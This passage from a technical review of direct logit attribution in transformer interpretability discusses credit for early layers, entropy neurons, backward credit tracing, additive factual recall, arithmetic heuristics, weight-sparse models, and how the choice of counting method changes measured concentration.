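| SmolLM2 (360M) | 62 | 3,822 |
| OLMo-2 (1B) | 75 | 3,483 |
| Gemma-3 (1B) | 215 | 3,224 |
| Mistral (7B) | 356 | 11,114 |

Gemma-3 has nearly three times as many direct writers as OLMo-2, a model of about the same size, but slightly fewer components in total. SmolLM2 has fewer direct writers than GPT-2 but almost four times as many components in total. The same pattern appears among small models that share their architecture and training data and differ mainly in their neurons' activation function. The ReLU model has 30 direct writers and 182 components in total, whereas the sigmoid model has 35 and 99.

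Removing everything in the trace changed the prediction at least 97% of the time in twelve models that other groups had trained. This is weak evidence that the models depend on the components the trace adds, because the removal also includes the direct writers. A better test removes only the sources that the trace assigns to a component. In the model with the GPT-2 small architecture, this reduced the component's activation by two thirds, while removing the same number of random upstream components left it unchanged. The trace therefore finds real inputs, though a drop in one component's activation need not change the model's answer.

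### What later layers do to an early write

An early component is hard to score mostly because of what later layers add in response to what it writes. Gema and colleagues, whose LOCOS method ranks retrieval heads by what they write towards the answer, list three sources of error in the direct projection, from least to most severe for early heads.

Rescaling by the final normalisation has the mildest effect, barely changing the ranking at any one step of generation. But the scale varies from step to step, so when an analyst averages raw projections over many steps, some steps count for more than others.

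Later attention heads cause more problems because they read what an early head writes and can add to it or counteract it. If an early head directly adds 1 to the answer's logit and this causes a later head to subtract 1.5, the early head's net effect is −0.5, but DLA still gives it +1, which has the wrong sign.

MLP blocks are the hardest case. If an early head copies the identity of the Eiffel Tower to the final position and a later MLP block turns it into "Paris", the head's output may have no projection on "Paris".

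According to Gema and colleagues, only the first two errors are linear in the head's write, so a learned linear map such as the tuned lens could in principle correct them. The write's effect through later attention is linear only while the attention patterns stay fixed. An S-inhibition head changes those patterns, and this effect passes through a softmax, which is nonlinear. The tuned lens also works on one position at a time, so it cannot account for a write that a later head moves to another position.

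The correction had mixed results when Gema and colleagues tried it on Gemma-3-27B, the model on which a score based on attention alone had outperformed LOCOS. The corrected ranking closed much of the gap when they ablated many heads, but when they ablated only a few, ablating the top heads from the uncorrected ranking did more damage.

Oskin measured how much of an early write the output weights can read. In the 12-layer model, a write made before the second layer keeps about a tenth of its direction at the output, compared with up to eight tenths for a write in the last third of the layers. A related test of connections between components in the middle of the model projected the writing component's output onto the unembedding and compared the result with what the reading component responds to. The two were essentially uncorrelated (−0.02).

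The preprint then replaced the unembedding with reference vectors taken from the reader's own layer. It built each vector by substituting a candidate token into many contexts and averaging the inputs to that layer's MLP block. Measured against these vectors, the same connections had a correlation of +0.28 and beat a random control of the same size in 76% of cases. The correlation is modest, but these connections had seemed not to exist when measured through the unembedding, so a near-zero projection onto the unembedding is weak evidence that a component in the middle of a model does nothing.

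### Do late layers get too much credit?

If what early layers write projects poorly onto the output weights, DLA should score late layers higher whether or not they matter more. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that LOCOS has this problem, and point out that the top-scoring groups of heads were spread across a wider range of layers under token matching, which involves no projection. They conclude that their map of high scores by layer describes only the scores and doesn't show where retrieval happens.

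Oskin compared direct credit with effect by dividing the 12-layer model into an earlier and a later half. The later half received about twice as much direct credit. But removing the 16 highest-ranked components from the earlier half changed 29% of predictions, almost as many as the 32% changed by removing the top 16 from the later half.

Neither figure is noise, since removing the same number of components at random from the whole model changed at most 5% of predictions. However, counting changed predictions is a coarse measure, because a removal can halve the winning token's logit and still leave it in first place. The later half may therefore have lost more of its support than the difference between 32 and 29 suggests.

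But the comparison could also easily understate how much the model depends on its early layers. The 16 components removed from the earlier half were those with the most direct credit. Components that act only through later ones would not have been selected, so the earlier half's most influential components may not have been removed.

The result comes from one small model, and the preprint notes that the pattern does not always hold in models trained by other groups. In all eleven of those models for which it reports the figure, however, the last quarter of the layers contained most of the main direct contributors, from 55% in Gemma-3 1B to 93% in SmolLM2. An even spread would put 25% there. Oskin cautions that these shares show which layers get credit for a prediction, and those are not necessarily the layers that determine it.

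Because of this skew, researchers can learn little from DLA about individual neurons in the first layers. In the 12-layer model, Oskin recorded which components were among the strongest direct contributors to each of 1.5 million predictions, and used the predicted tokens to describe what each component writes. In the last layer, 95% of neurons appeared at least 20 times, the preprint's threshold for a description, but only 1–2% of neurons in the first layers did.

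The concentration of direct contributions in late layers is probably not just an artifact of DLA. In the preprint's search for small sets of components that could reproduce a prediction with everything else at that position set to zero, the last quarter of the layers still supplied 28–76% of the members, depending on the model. This isn't independent confirmation, because the search takes its candidates partly from the direct ranking, but it suggests that late layers do a large share of the computation at the final position. How much DLA exaggerates that share remains an open question.

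### Late components that DLA misses

Direct logit attribution can understate a component's effect even when the component is close to the output. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in the last layer that change a model's output while contributing almost nothing directly to any logit. They are called entropy neurons because they affect how evenly the model spreads probability over the vocabulary.

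The unembedding matrix maps some directions in the residual stream almost to zero, and these directions make up its effective null space. An entropy neuron writes mostly into this space, so DLA gives it a score near zero for every token. Its output still increases the norm of the final residual stream, which raises σ, the number that LayerNorm divides by.

For example, suppose an entropy neuron raises σ from 10 to 12. A logit difference of 3.0 then shrinks to 2.5 (ignoring β), and the odds in favour of the preferred token fall from about 20 to 1 to about 12 to 1. Every other logit difference shrinks by the same proportion, so the tokens keep their order but the model becomes less confident.

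To find such neurons, the 2024 paper measured what fraction of each neuron's output vector lies in the effective null space. It also computed 1 − DE/TE, where TE is the neuron's total effect and DE is the part that bypasses the final LayerNorm. In GPT-2 small, the neurons with the largest fraction in the null space also had the largest effects through LayerNorm. The last layer of LLaMA2 7B contains a distinct group of neurons with the same two properties, so the mechanism isn't limited to the GPT-2 family.

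DLA excludes this effect because it holds σ fixed. When Baroni and colleagues calculate direct effects, they recompute the normalisation after removing the neuron, which includes the effect. When they cumulatively ablated the top three of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium, the entropy of the model's predictions changed by a much larger proportion than its loss, and the neurons had little influence on which token ranked first.

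Replacing σ with a constant disables these neurons, and Baroni and colleagues found that models without LayerNorm are overconfident. The missing neurons don't fully explain this. With the top three neurons ablated, the models with and without LayerNorm had matching entropies of about 2.785, but their losses still differed by about 0.06, or 2%.

Leaving out entropy neurons does little harm to an explanation of why a model prefers "Mary" to "John", since rescaling every logit cannot reverse a preference. But it matters for explaining why the model gives "Mary" a probability of 49% and not 80%, because DLA could miss a neuron one step from the output that is part of the reason.

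### Working backwards from the last step

People who use DLA can accept all of this and still defend the method as a starting point. The late head in the two-step model is as necessary as the early one, because the early head's signal would have no effect without it. Every influence on the prediction passes through the final residual stream, so a search that starts from the stream's largest contributors and works backwards can reach causes that have a DLA score of zero.

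Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, turn this idea into a procedure called UNPACK, which needs only one run of the model. It starts with each component's direct contribution to the target logit, which they call its credit. UNPACK divides an attention head's credit among source positions and an MLP block's credit among neurons. It then passes each share to the earlier components that contributed to that position or neuron, and repeats until the credit reaches the input tokens.

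The division among earlier components works because attention scores are dot products. Write X_q for the stream at the position a head writes to, X_s for the stream at a position it reads from, and ⟨·,·⟩ for the head's scaled query–key product. Since X_q is a sum of earlier outputs c_k,

⟨X_q, X_s⟩ = Σ_k ⟨c_k, X_s⟩

Each earlier component thus supplies a definite part of the score that directs the head's attention. UNPACK splits the keys and values in the same way, and gives the query, key and value routes a third of the credit each. In the two-step model, a procedure of this kind passes the late head's credit back to the early head if it follows the input carrying the signal. With one early head and ten late ones, it would trace all ten back to the early head, the single cause that the spread attribution didn't show.

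Chen and colleagues tested the procedure on 100 prompts of the Mary and John type in GPT-2 small. When they traced back through the name movers' queries, the S-inhibition heads appeared in every trace and had a median rank of 1 among earlier heads. When they traced back through the name movers' keys, the S-inhibition heads appeared in only 48% of traces and had a median rank of 10. UNPACK therefore recovered both the connection between the two groups of heads and its route through the queries, in agreement with the path-patching results.

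Tracing recovered the earlier steps nearly as well. Duplicate-token heads appeared in 95% of traces through the S-inhibition heads' values, and induction heads in 96%. Previous-token heads appeared in 98% of traces through the induction heads' keys. Chen and colleagues started each of these traces at heads that earlier work had identified, so the experiment tests single steps rather than an unaided search from the output. They also excluded layer 0 heads from the rankings.

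The strength of individual connections seems to be informative in larger models too. In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues scored how strongly each component influences later attention heads and later MLP blocks. They removed the component's output from the input to one of these two groups and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. Within each layer, the rank correlation between the score and this drop in performance ranged from 0.72 to 0.96.

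Tracing credit backwards still doesn't establish what caused the answer. Components in layer 0 received high credit on every prompt, whether or not the prompt posed the task, so they behave more like a constant bias than part of the circuit. Chen and colleagues could see this only by comparing the original prompts with matched controls that removed the task. On the controls, circuit components in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the traced inputs 30–70 percentage points less often, while layer 0 hardly changed. In layers 7 and 8, which contain all the S-inhibition heads, the drop was about 15 points. The rate for components outside the circuit fell by as much as 19 points, so the comparison is much less useful for identifying the heads that control the last step.

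## The view that spread contributions mean the work is shared

On a third view, there may be no simpler mechanism behind a long list of small contributions, although researchers who trace predictions backwards hope to find one. If hundreds of components each push weakly towards the answer, the model chose it through their combined effect, and any short list leaves out part of the mechanism. Even in Chinchilla, where 45 components supplied four-fifths of the positive contributions, many small ones supplied the rest.

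### How weak pushes produce a confident answer

Suppose a model must complete "The Colosseum is in the country of", and its vocabulary has 61 tokens: "Italy", ten other words associated with the Colosseum (such as "Rome") and fifty other countries. Five components respond to "Colosseum", and each adds 1 to the logit of every associated word, including "Italy". Another five respond to "country", and each adds 1 to the logit of every country.

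| | "Italy" | "Rome" and each other associated word | "Spain" and each other country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five components that respond to "Colosseum" | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Five components that respond to "country" | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Sum | 10 | 5 | 5 |

With only the "Colosseum" components, Italy would have a probability of 9%, tied with ten other words. With only the "country" components, it would have 2%, tied with fifty other countries. With all ten components, its probability is 71%, because the softmax makes a word with a 5-logit lead about 148 times as likely as any single rival. No single component puts Italy ahead of both Rome and Spain, but together they do, and Italy stays first if any one component is removed.

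As in the comparison of Mary and John, the choice of rival token can hide part of the mechanism. When the rival is Spain, the "country" components contribute nothing to the logit difference. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) avoids this problem by measuring contributions to the difference between the correct token's logit and the average logit.

DLA expresses any transformer's logit as a sum of contributions from its components, so a long list of small contributions is not, by itself, evidence that the components share the work.

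### Factual recall as a sum

Chughtai and colleagues ask for more than a long list. They call a model's method additive if it meets three conditions:

- Several components independently make positive direct contributions to the correct answer.
- These components differ in which tokens they favour.
- Their contributions combine on the correct answer, even if some of the components would rank another token first.

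The second condition excludes a model that just adds up identical copies of one component. Their example is a model that has to determine whether a number is divisible by 6. It could memorise the answers, which would not be additive. Alternatively, one part could add 1 to "true" for even numbers and another could add 1 for multiples of 3, against a constant bias of 1.5 towards "false". Neither part can overcome the bias alone, so "true" wins only when both contribute.

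The researchers tested this account on 106 prompts like the Colosseum one, covering ten relations, mainly in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They split each attention head's direct contribution by source token. They called a head a subject head if the subject's tokens ("The Colosseum") contributed more than ten times as much as the relation's tokens ("is in the country of"). Relation heads have the opposite ratio, and mixed heads fall between the two.

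Subject heads extract facts about the subject even when those facts are irrelevant to the prompt. For example, one still raises the logit for "basketball" when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from. Relation heads raise the logits for many countries, or many sports, whatever the subject. To test this, the researchers replaced the outputs of the top five relation heads with their outputs on a prompt about a different subject. Performance did not fall on average on the sport prompts, but the logit difference fell slightly on the country prompts. MLP blocks at the final position also raise the logits for many answers that fit the relation, without favouring the correct one.

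The model's top-ranked tokens show signs of both kinds of contribution. For the Colosseum prompt, "Italy" ranks first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. Albania fits the relation because it is a country, but it doesn't fit the subject. Rome is a fact about the subject but is a city.

After setting aside several components that suppress the answer, Chughtai and colleagues attribute 18% of the correct logit to subject heads, 24% to relation heads, 27% to mixed heads and 30% to MLP blocks. They also removed each class's direct path to the output but left the indirect paths alone, so later components could not compensate for the removal. The table gives the resulting rise in loss for three of the relations.

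| Relation | Original loss | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is in the country of | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| plays the sport of | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

All four classes matter for countries. Removing the relation heads' direct contributions raises the loss to about 4.1, which is equivalent to the correct country's typical probability falling from 60% to under 2%. But subject heads matter little for sports, and relation heads matter little for nutrients, so the four classes do not always share the work. The researchers also concede that the boundaries between types of head are somewhat arbitrary.

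The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model departs from the scheme. One of its heads attends only to the relation but raises the logit of the correct sport for each athlete. When Chughtai and colleagues stopped the relation's tokens from attending to the subject, the head raised the logits of much the same sports for every athlete. An earlier step had evidently copied information about the athlete into the relation's tokens. The contributions still add up at the output, but they are less independent than in the smaller model.

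Later research supports the idea that several routes add up. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examines how four open models recall facts that depend on a stated year. In one route, the year changes the representation of the subject, and attention heads read the answer from it. In the other, the final position reads the year directly, and MLP blocks turn it into a preference for the right answer. The two contributions add up, and most queries use both, in varying proportions.

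How widely the work is spread seems to depend on the fact being recalled. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a relation's specificity, estimated from the range of answers it allows, predicts how much individual heads concentrate the features specific to that relation. An attribution for one relation is therefore a poor guide to factual recall in general.

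### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

In arithmetic, the weak contributions come from individual neurons. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in four models, mainly Llama3-8B, which has a single token for each whole number up to 1,000. Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position. MLP blocks in the middle and late layers then produce the answer.

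The researchers patched the neurons in those blocks one at a time. They found that the top 200 in each layer, about 1.5%, were enough for correct answers when they fixed the rest at their averages. Over 16 layers, that is 3,200 neurons for each operator. Nikankin and colleagues call this set sparse, and it is a small fraction of the model, but thousands of neurons still contribute to one answer.

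Each neuron follows a narrow rule. One neuron in layer 24 fires for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the logits of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises those of numbers from 140 to 160. None of the three can subtract, but together they give 158 the highest total, because it is the only number whose logit all three raise. Nikankin and colleagues call the model's collection of such rules a bag of heuristics. They matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one type of rule they had defined.

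Knocking out all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the prompts their rule covers by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on other prompts. The researchers attribute the remaining accuracy to other rules that still support the right answer, and to some neurons failing to fire on prompts they should cover. In a second experiment, they used each prompt's numbers to predict which rules should apply, then removed neurons that follow those rules. This did far more damage than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply.

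The model's mistakes also fit a sum of many weak contributions. On average, prompts that Llama3-8B got wrong had more applicable heuristic neurons than prompts it got right, but the neurons' combined contribution to the correct answer was slightly lower. The total contribution seems to matter more than the number of neurons, although the difference was small and came from a sample of 100 prompts.

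A table of direct contributions would still miss some of these neurons. Those that respond to only one of the two numbers often write features that later layers use, and they may contribute little to any answer directly. Nikankin and colleagues found the 3,200 neurons with patching, which also counts indirect effects.

Research since 2024 has challenged the claim that the heuristics form an unordered collection. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate groups of MLP neurons for different digit positions. Intervening on a group selectively changes its digit of the answer, and the pattern recurs across many models and ways of splitting numbers into tokens. On this account, many neurons still share the work, but they are organised by digit position. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reviews the evidence for heuristics and for structured algorithms, and concludes that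 there is still no unified account.

### Components that work only together

Components can also share work without their effects adding up. For example, ten components might produce 3 logits only when all ten are intact. Removing any one then lowers the logit by 3, but restoring any one to a model that lacks the other nine adds nothing.

van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, found a pattern rather like this in a model for symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a set of data points. The model has an encoder, which processes the data, and a decoder, which writes the formula one symbol at a time. The researchers replaced each encoder component in turn with its average output and ranked the components by how much this changed the score for an operator such as sin. They then replaced the whole set with averages and restored components one by one, starting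 from the top of the ranking. The first 50 brought no improvement, and the circuit passed the researchers' tests only once almost every component was back.

van Breda and Acar call this procedure direct logit attribution and conclude that DLA is a poor way to find circuits. That isn't the standard meaning of the term, because their procedure measures the total effect of patching one component at a time. DLA proper could not score these components at all, because they write to the encoder's stream and reach the output only through the decoder. The experiment is good evidence against assembling a circuit from individual rankings, but it doesn't test DLA.

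A score that stays flat while 50 components are restored also fits poorly with a simple additive account, in which restoring any component in the Colosseum example would raise Italy's logit at once. The flat score suggests that many components must be present before any can help. However, the result depends on what replaces the missing components' outputs, since gains came earlier when the researchers used outputs from altered inputs instead of averages.

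A search that tested components in combination did better, finding a 57-component circuit for sin that kept the operator among the model's top three predictions every time. But the circuits from this search used 40–78% of the model, and only 13 of the 28 passed all the researchers' tests. Van Breda and Acar suggest that a vocabulary of about 20 symbols forces the model to spread information widely. If they are right, their result may not carry over to language models, which have far larger vocabularies.

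### What weight-sparse models suggest

Perhaps an ordinary model's computations look spread out only because neurons are the wrong unit of analysis. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept a combination of neurons. A single concept would then appear as many small entries in a DLA table.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained GPT-2-like models on Python code using a method that discourages this kind of packing. After every training update, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which makes it harder to spread a concept across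 many of them.

The researchers compared a sparse model with an ordinary dense one that had the same loss on its training data. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible completions, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a given loss with every other part of the model fixed at its average value. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given loss.

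One circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP block writes one signal that marks the opening quotation mark and another that records its type. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Removing a task's small circuit severely damaged performance, so the sparse models had no adequate backup.

The 16-fold difference shows that these tasks don't require as many parts as a dense model uses, but it doesn't explain why the dense model uses them. The dense model might run the same simple algorithm spread across many neurons, or it might have learned a method that itself involves more parts.

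Gao and colleagues have some evidence for the first possibility. One sparse model computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so a long enough list dilutes the signal and causes an error. Long lists cause the same error in dense models of similar ability. The researchers also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change into the dense model, the dense model's probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. Both the list test and the paired-model test are preliminary and used small models. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, so repeating the comparison on frontier models would be hard.

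Gao and colleagues report that, even with sparse training, concepts remain spread across several nodes on harder tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short description could predict when a single weight matters on text not used to write the description. Descriptions predicted this reliably for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights they sampled in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Weights are a better unit of analysis in sparse models, but most still lack a simple description. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the small circuits don't match what the sparse models compute.

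### Four explanations of a spread attribution

A spread attribution could arise in at least four ways, and a DLA table for one prompt cannot separate them.

If components share the computation, they should promote different sets of tokens and respond to different parts of the prompt. Replacing "Colosseum" with "Eiffel Tower" should change some contributions and leave others unchanged, as it largely does those of the relation heads in the smaller Pythia model. No small group of components should produce the answer by itself. If the contributions also add independently, removing more components should lower the answer's logit steadily. A sudden drop would suggest that the components work only in combination.

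Contributions can also look spread because the units are poorly chosen. For example, ten neurons that always fire together in fixed proportions are pieces of a single feature. The best evidence for this explanation would be another way of dividing up the same model that explains the behaviour equally well with far fewer parts. The weight-sparse results don't provide this evidence because they compare different models. Within one model, many researchers look for better units with sparse autoencoders, which learn to rewrite activations as combinations of a few active features. But Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as these learned features, so attributing the spread to the choice of neurons as units requires specific evidence.

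A long list of contributions can have a small net effect because most of them cancel. If 200 components each add 0.5 to a logit difference and 194 each subtract 0.5, the net difference is 3. Such cancellation would make the sum of absolute contributions (here 197) far larger than the net total. Removing matched groups of positive and negative components together should also leave the preference almost unchanged. Some of the cancelling contributions may come from interference weights, which are accidental connections between features that share the same space in a dense model. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* gives the absence of these weights as the big advantage of training with sparse weights.

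Spread contributions can also come from one upstream cause that many later components copy to the output. If so, those components' contributions should rise and fall together from prompt to prompt, and changing the early component should change them all. An analyst has to test this by intervening on the original model, because a simplified replacement can hide the earlier step. Cross-layer transcoders, for example, are trained to replace a model's MLP blocks, and each transcoder feature can write to several later layers at once. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that, in a toy model with a known mechanism, these transcoders represented a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps.

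More than one of these explanations can apply to the same answer. Earlier research that Chughtai and colleagues build on found that early MLP blocks gather facts about a subject at its last token before later heads read them. The subject heads would then share an upstream source that the relation heads don't depend on. If the Colosseum example worked this way, ten components would write "Italy", but damaging that one early step could stop five of them from doing so.

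## Whether concentration depends on how contributions are counted

The word "concentrated" has no definite meaning until an analyst decides how to treat negative contributions, which total to use, what counts as one component, and which predictions to sample. If two analysts treat negative contributions differently, one can conclude from a list of direct contributions that a couple of components produced the answer, while the other concludes from the same list that nearly two hundred did. The other three choices can matter just as much.

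### Counting to 90 percent

Write κᵢ for component i's direct contribution to a logit or logit difference. An analyst can add these contributions up in three ways:

- the net total, N = Σ κᵢ
- the positive total, P, which includes only contributions above zero
- the absolute total, A = Σ |κᵢ|, which ignores signs

A simple measure of concentration is the smallest number of components needed to reach 90% of one of these totals. For N or P, the analyst ranks the components from most positive to most negative and adds their contributions until the sum reaches 0.9N or 0.9P. For A, the analyst ranks the components by the absolute values of their contributions and adds those values until the sum reaches 0.9A.

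Suppose two components add 2.0 each to a logit difference, 100 add 0.1 each, and 100 subtract 0.1 each.

| Total used | Value | 90% of it | Components needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2 |
| Positive | 14.0 | 12.6 | 88 |
| Absolute | 24.0 | 21.6 | 178 |

The two large components contribute 4.0, which is more than 90% of the net total. Reaching 90% of the positive total takes those two plus 86 small components, which contribute 8.6. Reaching 90% of the absolute total takes the same two plus 176 small components, which contribute 17.6 in absolute value.

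The net count stops once the two large components bring the running sum to 4.0. If the analyst kept adding, the sum would climb to 14.0 before the negative contributions brought it back down to 4.0. Any 40 of the small positive components also sum to 4.0, so subtracting them from the total leaves zero, just as subtracting the two large ones does. The rule picks the large pair because it is the smallest set that sums to the net.

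The net count is also unreliable when N is close to zero, because a tiny change in one contribution can then change the count a lot. If N is zero or negative, the count is not meaningful. The problem gets worse when an analyst repeatedly divides by a net total while tracing credit back through the layers. Oskin notes that Chen and colleagues found this repeated division made their ranking no better than chance, and that they prevented this by setting a minimum size for the divisor.

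### Measures without a threshold

Other measures use the whole distribution and need no 90% threshold. The participation ratio is

PR = (Σ |κᵢ|)² / Σ κᵢ²

If k components contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, PR equals k. In the worked example it is 24² / 10 = 57.6, well below the absolute count of 178, because squaring gives the two large components most of the weight in the denominator. Using the signed sum in the numerator lowers PR to 4² / 10 = 1.6. This signed version would be zero if the contributions cancelled completely, so it does not estimate a number of components.

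Entropy treats each component's share of the absolute total as a probability, pᵢ = |κᵢ| / A:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Raising e to the power H gives the number of equal contributors that would have the same entropy, here about 146. Dividing H by the logarithm of the number of components gives a normalised entropy between 0 (one component contributes everything) and 1 (all contribute equally), here 0.94. Because negative numbers have no real logarithm, the analyst has to take absolute values or omit negative contributions.

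The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, compares every pair among the n components:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |κᵢ − κⱼ| / (2n Σ κᵢ)

The Gini coefficient G is 0 when all contributions are equal and close to 1 when one component accounts for the whole total. In the example, G is 0.16 for the absolute values. For the signed values it is 3.5, well above its usual maximum of 1, because negative contributions increase the differences in the numerator and reduce the total in the denominator.

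The Gini coefficient and normalised entropy also depend on how many inactive components the analyst includes. Adding 10,000 zero-contribution components to the example would raise the Gini coefficient from 0.16 to 0.98 and lower the normalised entropy from 0.94 to 0.54. The attribution would look much more concentrated by both measures, although no existing contribution had changed. The three 90% counts and the participation ratio would stay the same.

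Rescaling the contributions can also reverse a comparison of how concentrated they are. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divided GPT-2 small's residual stream into groups of directions, patched one group at a time, and calculated the Gini coefficient of the effects. In one of their five tests, the effects were more concentrated for their groups (0.63) than for groups from principal component analysis (0.50). Dividing each effect by its group's variance reversed the order, giving 0.38 for their groups and 0.51 for the principal component groups. These are patching effects, not direct contributions, but an analyst of direct contributions must also choose whether to rescale them.

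### Three counts of the same predictions

Oskin measured how much the choice of total matters in trained models. His main model is the 12-layer one described earlier, which he trained from scratch on web text. Each layer has 3,072 neurons and 768 attention channels, which makes 46,080 components in total. He measured contributions to the predicted token's logit relative to the average over the vocabulary, held the normalisation fixed, and left out the embeddings.

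For each of 115 predictions in which the model gave its top token a probability of at least 0.3, Oskin counted the components needed to reach 90% of the total contribution. The median was 53 components (about 0.1% of the model's components) for the net total, 11,974 (26%) for the positive total, and 23,971 (52%) for the absolute total.

Switching from the net to the absolute total multiplied the main model's count by 452. Changing the 90% threshold affects the net count much less. In five models that Oskin trained, lowering the threshold to 80% reduced the count by about a fifth to a quarter, and raising it to 99% increased the count by about the same proportion.

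He found a similar gap in twelve models trained by other groups:

| Model | Net count | Absolute count | Absolute ÷ net |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M parameters) | 81 | 21,390 | 264 |
| OPT (125M) | 31 | 3,291 | 106 |
| SmolLM2 (360M) | 60 | 39,802 | 658 |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | 71 | 55,140 | 777 |
| Gemma-3 (1B) | 208 | 66,695 | 321 |
| OLMo-2 (1B) | 76 | 62,299 | 820 |
| Llama-3.2 (1B) | 101 | 63,285 | 627 |
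| TinyLlama (1.1B) | 136 | 50,564 | 372 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 132 | 115,729 | 877 |
| Llama-3.2 (3B) | 162 | 122,212 | 752 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 191 | 210,394 | 1,102 |
| Mistral (7B) | 330 | 194,783 | 590 |

Some net counts differ slightly from the numbers of direct writers given earlier, which come from the smaller set of predictions that Oskin traced back through the model.

OPT has the smallest gap and is the only one of the twelve with ReLU neurons. A model that Oskin trained with ReLU had a similar ratio of 98. ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, so many neurons contribute nothing, which probably explains part of the difference.

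Larger models tend to be more spread when measured by the net count itself, but more concentrated when that count is taken as a share of all components. The net count tends to rise with model size, while its share falls from nearly 0.2% in GPT-2 to a few hundredths of a percent in the largest models. Size is far from the only influence, since the three models listed at 1 billion parameters have net counts of 76, 101 and 208.

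### Is the opposing mass just upkeep?

Oskin prefers the net count. In his main model, the contributions pushing against the predicted token add up to a median of 20 times the net, and across eighteen models the median is seven times. He attributes these opposing contributions to routine upkeep, in which layers carry information forward and keep the residual stream organised so that many concepts can share it. On this account, counting them would mix upkeep with the choice of a token.

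The main evidence is that much of what each layer writes can be predicted without knowing which token the model is about to choose. For each layer, Oskin fitted one fixed linear map from the incoming stream to the outgoing one and tested it on other positions. The map accounted for 74% of the layer's update at the median. This measure compares lengths. On the squared scale normally used for explained variance, the figure is about 55%. When he replaced one layer's output with the map's prediction, the model still chose the same token in a median of 92% of cases.

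But work that a fixed linear map can imitate can also help to choose a token. The direct path from the embedding to the unembedding, which links "Barack" to "Obama", is itself fixed and linear. In one of Oskin's experiments, the maps alone produced the model's token in about a quarter of predictions.

Oskin also looked for components that specifically suppress a losing token. For each model, he collected 100 pairs of positions that share their last four tokens but lead to different confident predictions. In the main model, the losing token's negative contributions were 0.96 times its positive ones at the position where it lost, compared with 0.97 for another plausible token and 1.02 for a random one. Reaching 90% of the losing token's negative total took 26% of components, the same share as after he randomly shuffled the signs. The results were similar in five other models.

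The opposing mass in these models therefore looks generic, which supports Oskin's account. But the comparison pools tens of thousands of components over ordinary text, so it could miss a few specialised heads such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. The opposing mass also varies with the input more in some models than in others. In Oskin's main model, about three quarters of the mass on both sides comes from each component's average output, which is the same at every position. That share is half in GPT-2 and a quarter in Gemma-3 and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

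Even if the opposing contributions are generic, components that largely cancel may still matter. The small components cancel only while both groups are active. In the worked example, if half of the 100 subtracting components were inactive on another prompt, the logit difference would rise by 5.0, more than the two large components contribute together. Some cancellation also comes from erasure, where a later component removes what an earlier one wrote, and layers in between may have used that information before it was removed.

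A few dozen components supply most of the net contribution, but Oskin's ablations show that the rest of the model also matters, and he doesn't claim otherwise. When he removed everything except these components at the position of the prediction, the predicted token's lead over its strongest rival fell by 10.8 logits, compared with 36.2 when he kept the same number of random components. In SmolLM2 and OLMo-2, keeping the top contributors was not much better than keeping random ones, since the typical loss was still 70% and 88% as large, respectively. Removing so much also deprives the remaining components of their inputs, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss comes from missing direct contributions.

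The argument for keeping signs is stronger when ranking components. Removing the 16 most positive contributors lowered the target logit by 5.1 times the average change in other tokens' logits. Removing the 16 largest by absolute value lowered it by only 2.9 times, because some of those components were lowering the target logit. An analyst looking for components that support an answer should therefore rank by signed contribution, whichever total the count uses.

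### What counts as one component

The count depends on what is treated as one component, even when the model is unchanged. When Oskin treated each attention head as one component instead of 64 channels, the median net count fell from 53 to 24, and attention's share of the counted components rose from 27% to 45%. Positive and negative contributions from channels in the same head cancel before counting, and one head replaces several of its channels in the list. Treating the whole model as one component would give a count of one.

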